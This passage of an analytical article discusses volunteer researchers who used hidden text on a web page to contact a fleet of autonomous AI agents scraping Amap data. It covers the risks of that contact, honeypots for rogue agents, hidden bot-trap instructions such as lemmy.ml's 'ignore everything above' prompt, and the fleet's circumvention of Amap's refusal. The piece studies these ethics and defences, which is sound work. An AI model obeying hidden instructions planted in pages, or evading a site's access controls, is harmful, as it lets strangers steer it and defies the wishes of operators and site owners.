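The message also risked undermining the researchers' finding that the agents were not coordinating. If the agents had begun passing the address to one another, nobody outside Tencent could have told whether they would have started communicating without the suggestion.

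### What later models may learn

Howard-Jones worried about the same message because samples of the exchange might end up in the training data of future models. A model could learn from them that agents that contact humans get asked to forward links, and might then refuse to communicate with people at all.

The samples could enter training data in two ways. Developers train models on text from the web, which now includes the full report and the press accounts. Developers may also train on records of what agents did in earlier runs. An exchange with the mailbox would appear there as an ordinary step in a task, and if the run got a good grade, training could reinforce it. That would teach a model to trust such services, the opposite of what Howard-Jones fears. Tencent's insider described the project as an evaluation only, so this second route may never have existed here. DoNews argues more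 broadly that even a test that changes no model can leave traces on the internet that shape later models.

Some informal evidence suggests that models learn whom to contact from their training data. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails whose senders said they were autonomous AI agents. Schneier supposed that the models' training data contained signs that he was someone to write to about security problems. A reader suggested spreading the word, before the next training run, that he doesn't answer AI agents. The agents could equally have found him with a web search, so the emails don't prove that training was responsible.

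Search may be a more serious route than training. One report is a tiny part of a training set, and its effect on a model's general attitude to people is probably too small to measure. But an agent with a web tool can look up a service before using it. DoNews has published the mailbox's address, so an agent that came across the mailbox today could find out its purpose within seconds.

Some of the resulting distrust would be healthy. An agent that ignores hidden offers from strangers is harder for criminals to steer, which its operator would surely prefer. Howard-Jones's fear would come true only if models that learned to distrust hidden offers also came to distrust people in general, and it is hard to say how far a model would generalise from a case like this.

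People who set traps for rogue agents have argued over the same problem. A commenter on *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* wanted nobody to name or describe existing decoys in public, because the post itself might end up in a rogue AI's training data. The post's author had considered that risk but still thought it better to publish, hoping that more people would build decoys. Another commenter thought it could help for agents to know about decoys, because an agent that suspects traps everywhere has to spend effort avoiding them. That suspicion is useful for decoys, which are meant to catch or deter agents, but the Swarmchasers also wanted agents to believe them, and suspicion makes that harder.

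### The operator's test

Amap had refused to give the agents its data, and the researchers then gave it to them. This did Amap little practical harm, because the figures were on public pages and each request concerned a single place. But if the Claude agent behind the mailbox fetched the data, rather than a researcher copying it from the page, the researchers were running one more automated intermediary of the kind they had criticised the fleet for using. The published exchange doesn't show which happened.

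The help could also spoil Tencent's evaluation. A grader who sees only the final answer can't tell whether an agent found the number itself or received it from a stranger, so the score would partly reflect the stranger's help.

The mailbox can't have changed the overall result much, given about ten messages and 216 places. It may have changed nothing in thread 6c22cd77, since the agent also had the number from elsewhere. The preliminary report, which had several of the answers on an open page, probably contaminated the test more, and it stayed online after the researchers closed the mailbox. Tencent could have avoided some of this by building the test differently. Simon Willison, who also wrote about the wiki case, advises laboratories to review what their sandboxes can reach and to design evaluations that the open web can't easily contaminate, according to DoNews.

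### Secrets and altered behaviour

The researchers' request for system details could have exposed Tencent's passwords or keys. Asking the agent to leave them out was a weak safeguard, and the agent's refusal was more effective. It would be safer to ask only questions whose complete and honest answers contain no secrets. Asking for a list of running programs does not meet that standard. "What is your task?" usually does, although a model might quote confidential instructions in reply.

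Making contact also changes what the researchers are studying. An agent that has read an offer of help may stop looking for its own way past Amap, or may look harder because someone has shown interest. It may also copy the researchers' vocabulary. In a laboratory, researchers would run some agents with the offer and others without it, but the Swarmchasers had only one fleet, which was already running and outside their control.

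Most of the researchers' evidence about the fleet's methods predates the hidden text. The main counts of scans, network requests and drop boxes stop at 5 October, before the text went up. The preliminary report was already online in the last hours of that period and could have affected the data from then. But the description of what the agents did to Amap doesn't depend on anything they did after the researchers offered to help.

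### The case for a disguise

Outsiders who investigate rogue agents have few honest ways to learn what they need. Companies don't always report incidents, and they keep the agents' instructions and logs private. Investigators could get information from a running agent without anyone's permission, but only until the operator ends the task.

Laboratory work can't fully replace studying running agents. *Agents of Chaos*, a laboratory study of agents, says that existing safety evaluations are often too constrained and hard to relate to real use, and that researchers rarely test agents in messy social settings. The mailbox was such a setting, with real agents doing real tasks without a script. But the people responsible for those agents hadn't agreed to any of it.

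Website owners have also begun to use hidden instructions for defence. The second email in Schneier's post describes a survey of Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Its sender, which called itself an autonomous AI agent, wrote that 257 of the sites it could read ask new users to fill in an application, and that eight of these contain an instruction meant for machines. The largest, lemmy.ml, tells bots to ignore everything above and give the answer to 24+24. One site uses 59 characters that browsers don't display to tell applicants to list "safety" among their interests. A person wouldn't see that instruction, so an applicant that follows it is probably a machine.

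These traps are easier to defend than the mailbox. The site's owner has an obvious right to check who is applying, and the trick ends with a rejection and extracts nothing about the operator's systems. The Swarmchasers also placed their text on their own page, where nobody had forced the agents to go. But after detecting the agents, they kept up the disguise and began to ask about Tencent's environment, which needs more justification.

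They gained only a little from that step. The first requests had already shown that agents could find the report and act on hidden text, and the later answers added little information beyond the public traces.

The questions also probably did not need a disguise. At least one agent wrote to the researchers even though it seemed to know that they were investigating a fleet. The researchers could have offered the same data under their own name, explained that they studied AI agents and said that they would publish the answers. Fewer agents might have replied, but the replies would have been no harder to interpret, and the researchers could later have cited them as evidence that they had dealt fairly with agents. Putting a visible offer on some copies of the page and a hidden one on others would have shown how much the secrecy contributed.

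An honest address for agents might have other uses. The sender of the first email in Schneier's post complained that there was no channel for bots that want to be open about being bots, and that websites blocked it the same way whether or not it said it was an AI, which rewards concealment. The complaint is self-interested if an agent wrote it, and there are good reasons to block even bots that identify themselves. But a researcher who wants rogue agents to get in touch has to give them some reason to do so openly.

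### Advice for the next contact

Part of the report by Eicher and colleagues covers what people should consider when they interact with rogue agents in future. The project's leads discussed two lessons about contact with 岳, and these are the clearest in the interviews and press accounts. Elasky wanted people to deal with agents in a way that leaves them trustworthy, and both leads treated the request to pass on the mailbox as a hazard. Anyone repeating the experiment would do well to omit that request and to decide before the first message what to do if agents start talking to one another.

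Antipov reports that the researchers also call on companies that run agents to limit the agents' internet access and control their actions more closely. Elasky wants developers and evaluators to report incidents and publish safety assessments without waiting for outsiders to find the problem. Researchers would then have less reason to disguise themselves to question agents.

The researchers also asked AI models for feedback, which the full report covers in a separate section. The detailed press accounts don't include the models' answers. Such feedback is easy to get and could help catch mistakes. For example, a model may notice that a draft message looks like an attempt to steal passwords, or that an instruction to forward an address could spread. The feedback is less useful as a substitute for the agents' consent, because a model giving advice in a calm conversation is in a different position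 from one with an unfinished task and an unexpected offer of help, even if the two are copies of the same model. Models also tend to adjust their opinions to how a question is framed, so researchers who want criticism of a plan should avoid presenting it as their own.

### Whom to tell first

The Swarmchasers published before telling Tencent, and the agents read what they published. This problem is unusual because ordinary programs don't read about their own flaws and change their behaviour in response.

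Security companies often warn those affected before publishing their findings. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), a report by the security company Hunt.io, describes a hacking campaign against government and financial systems in four countries. Hunt.io had found an open directory containing the hackers' scripts and the victims' source code. On 6 July it notified the affected organisations and the national CERTs, which coordinate each country's response to computer attacks, and held back its report for seven days.

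By that example, Alibaba and the company whose map key had leaked should have been among the first to hear, because Alibaba could protect its pre-production servers and the other company could cancel its key. Telling them privately would not have alerted the agents or given the operator time to hide anything.

Whether to warn the operator is a harder question. Hunt.io had no reason to warn the hackers, but Tencent wasn't a criminal gang, and it was in the best position to stop the agents quickly. The Swarmchasers could have contacted the cloud company even without knowing who ran the agents, and the company could have found out which team or customer was responsible. A warned operator might end the activity quietly and never admit to it. Setting a short deadline before publication would largely address this risk, because the researchers would already have copies of the public records and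 could publish them whatever the operator did.

If the researchers had notified Tencent early, they would probably have lost the conversations, since Tencent might have stopped the agents before 7 October. That would have been a small loss, because the agents were looking up park entrances. Covert contact would be easier to justify if an operator denied that its agents were causing harm and refused to stop them, and if the agents' answers could help limit the damage.

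The public also has a claim to know, particularly the owners of other sites that the agents might be using. They need a description of the methods more than the agents' answers to test questions. The Swarmchasers could have withheld those answers until the fleet had stopped. Howard-Jones told 岳 that AI companies have not generally adopted a mature framework for disclosing such incidents, so for now each group of volunteers has to decide the order of disclosure for itself, often while the agents are still running.
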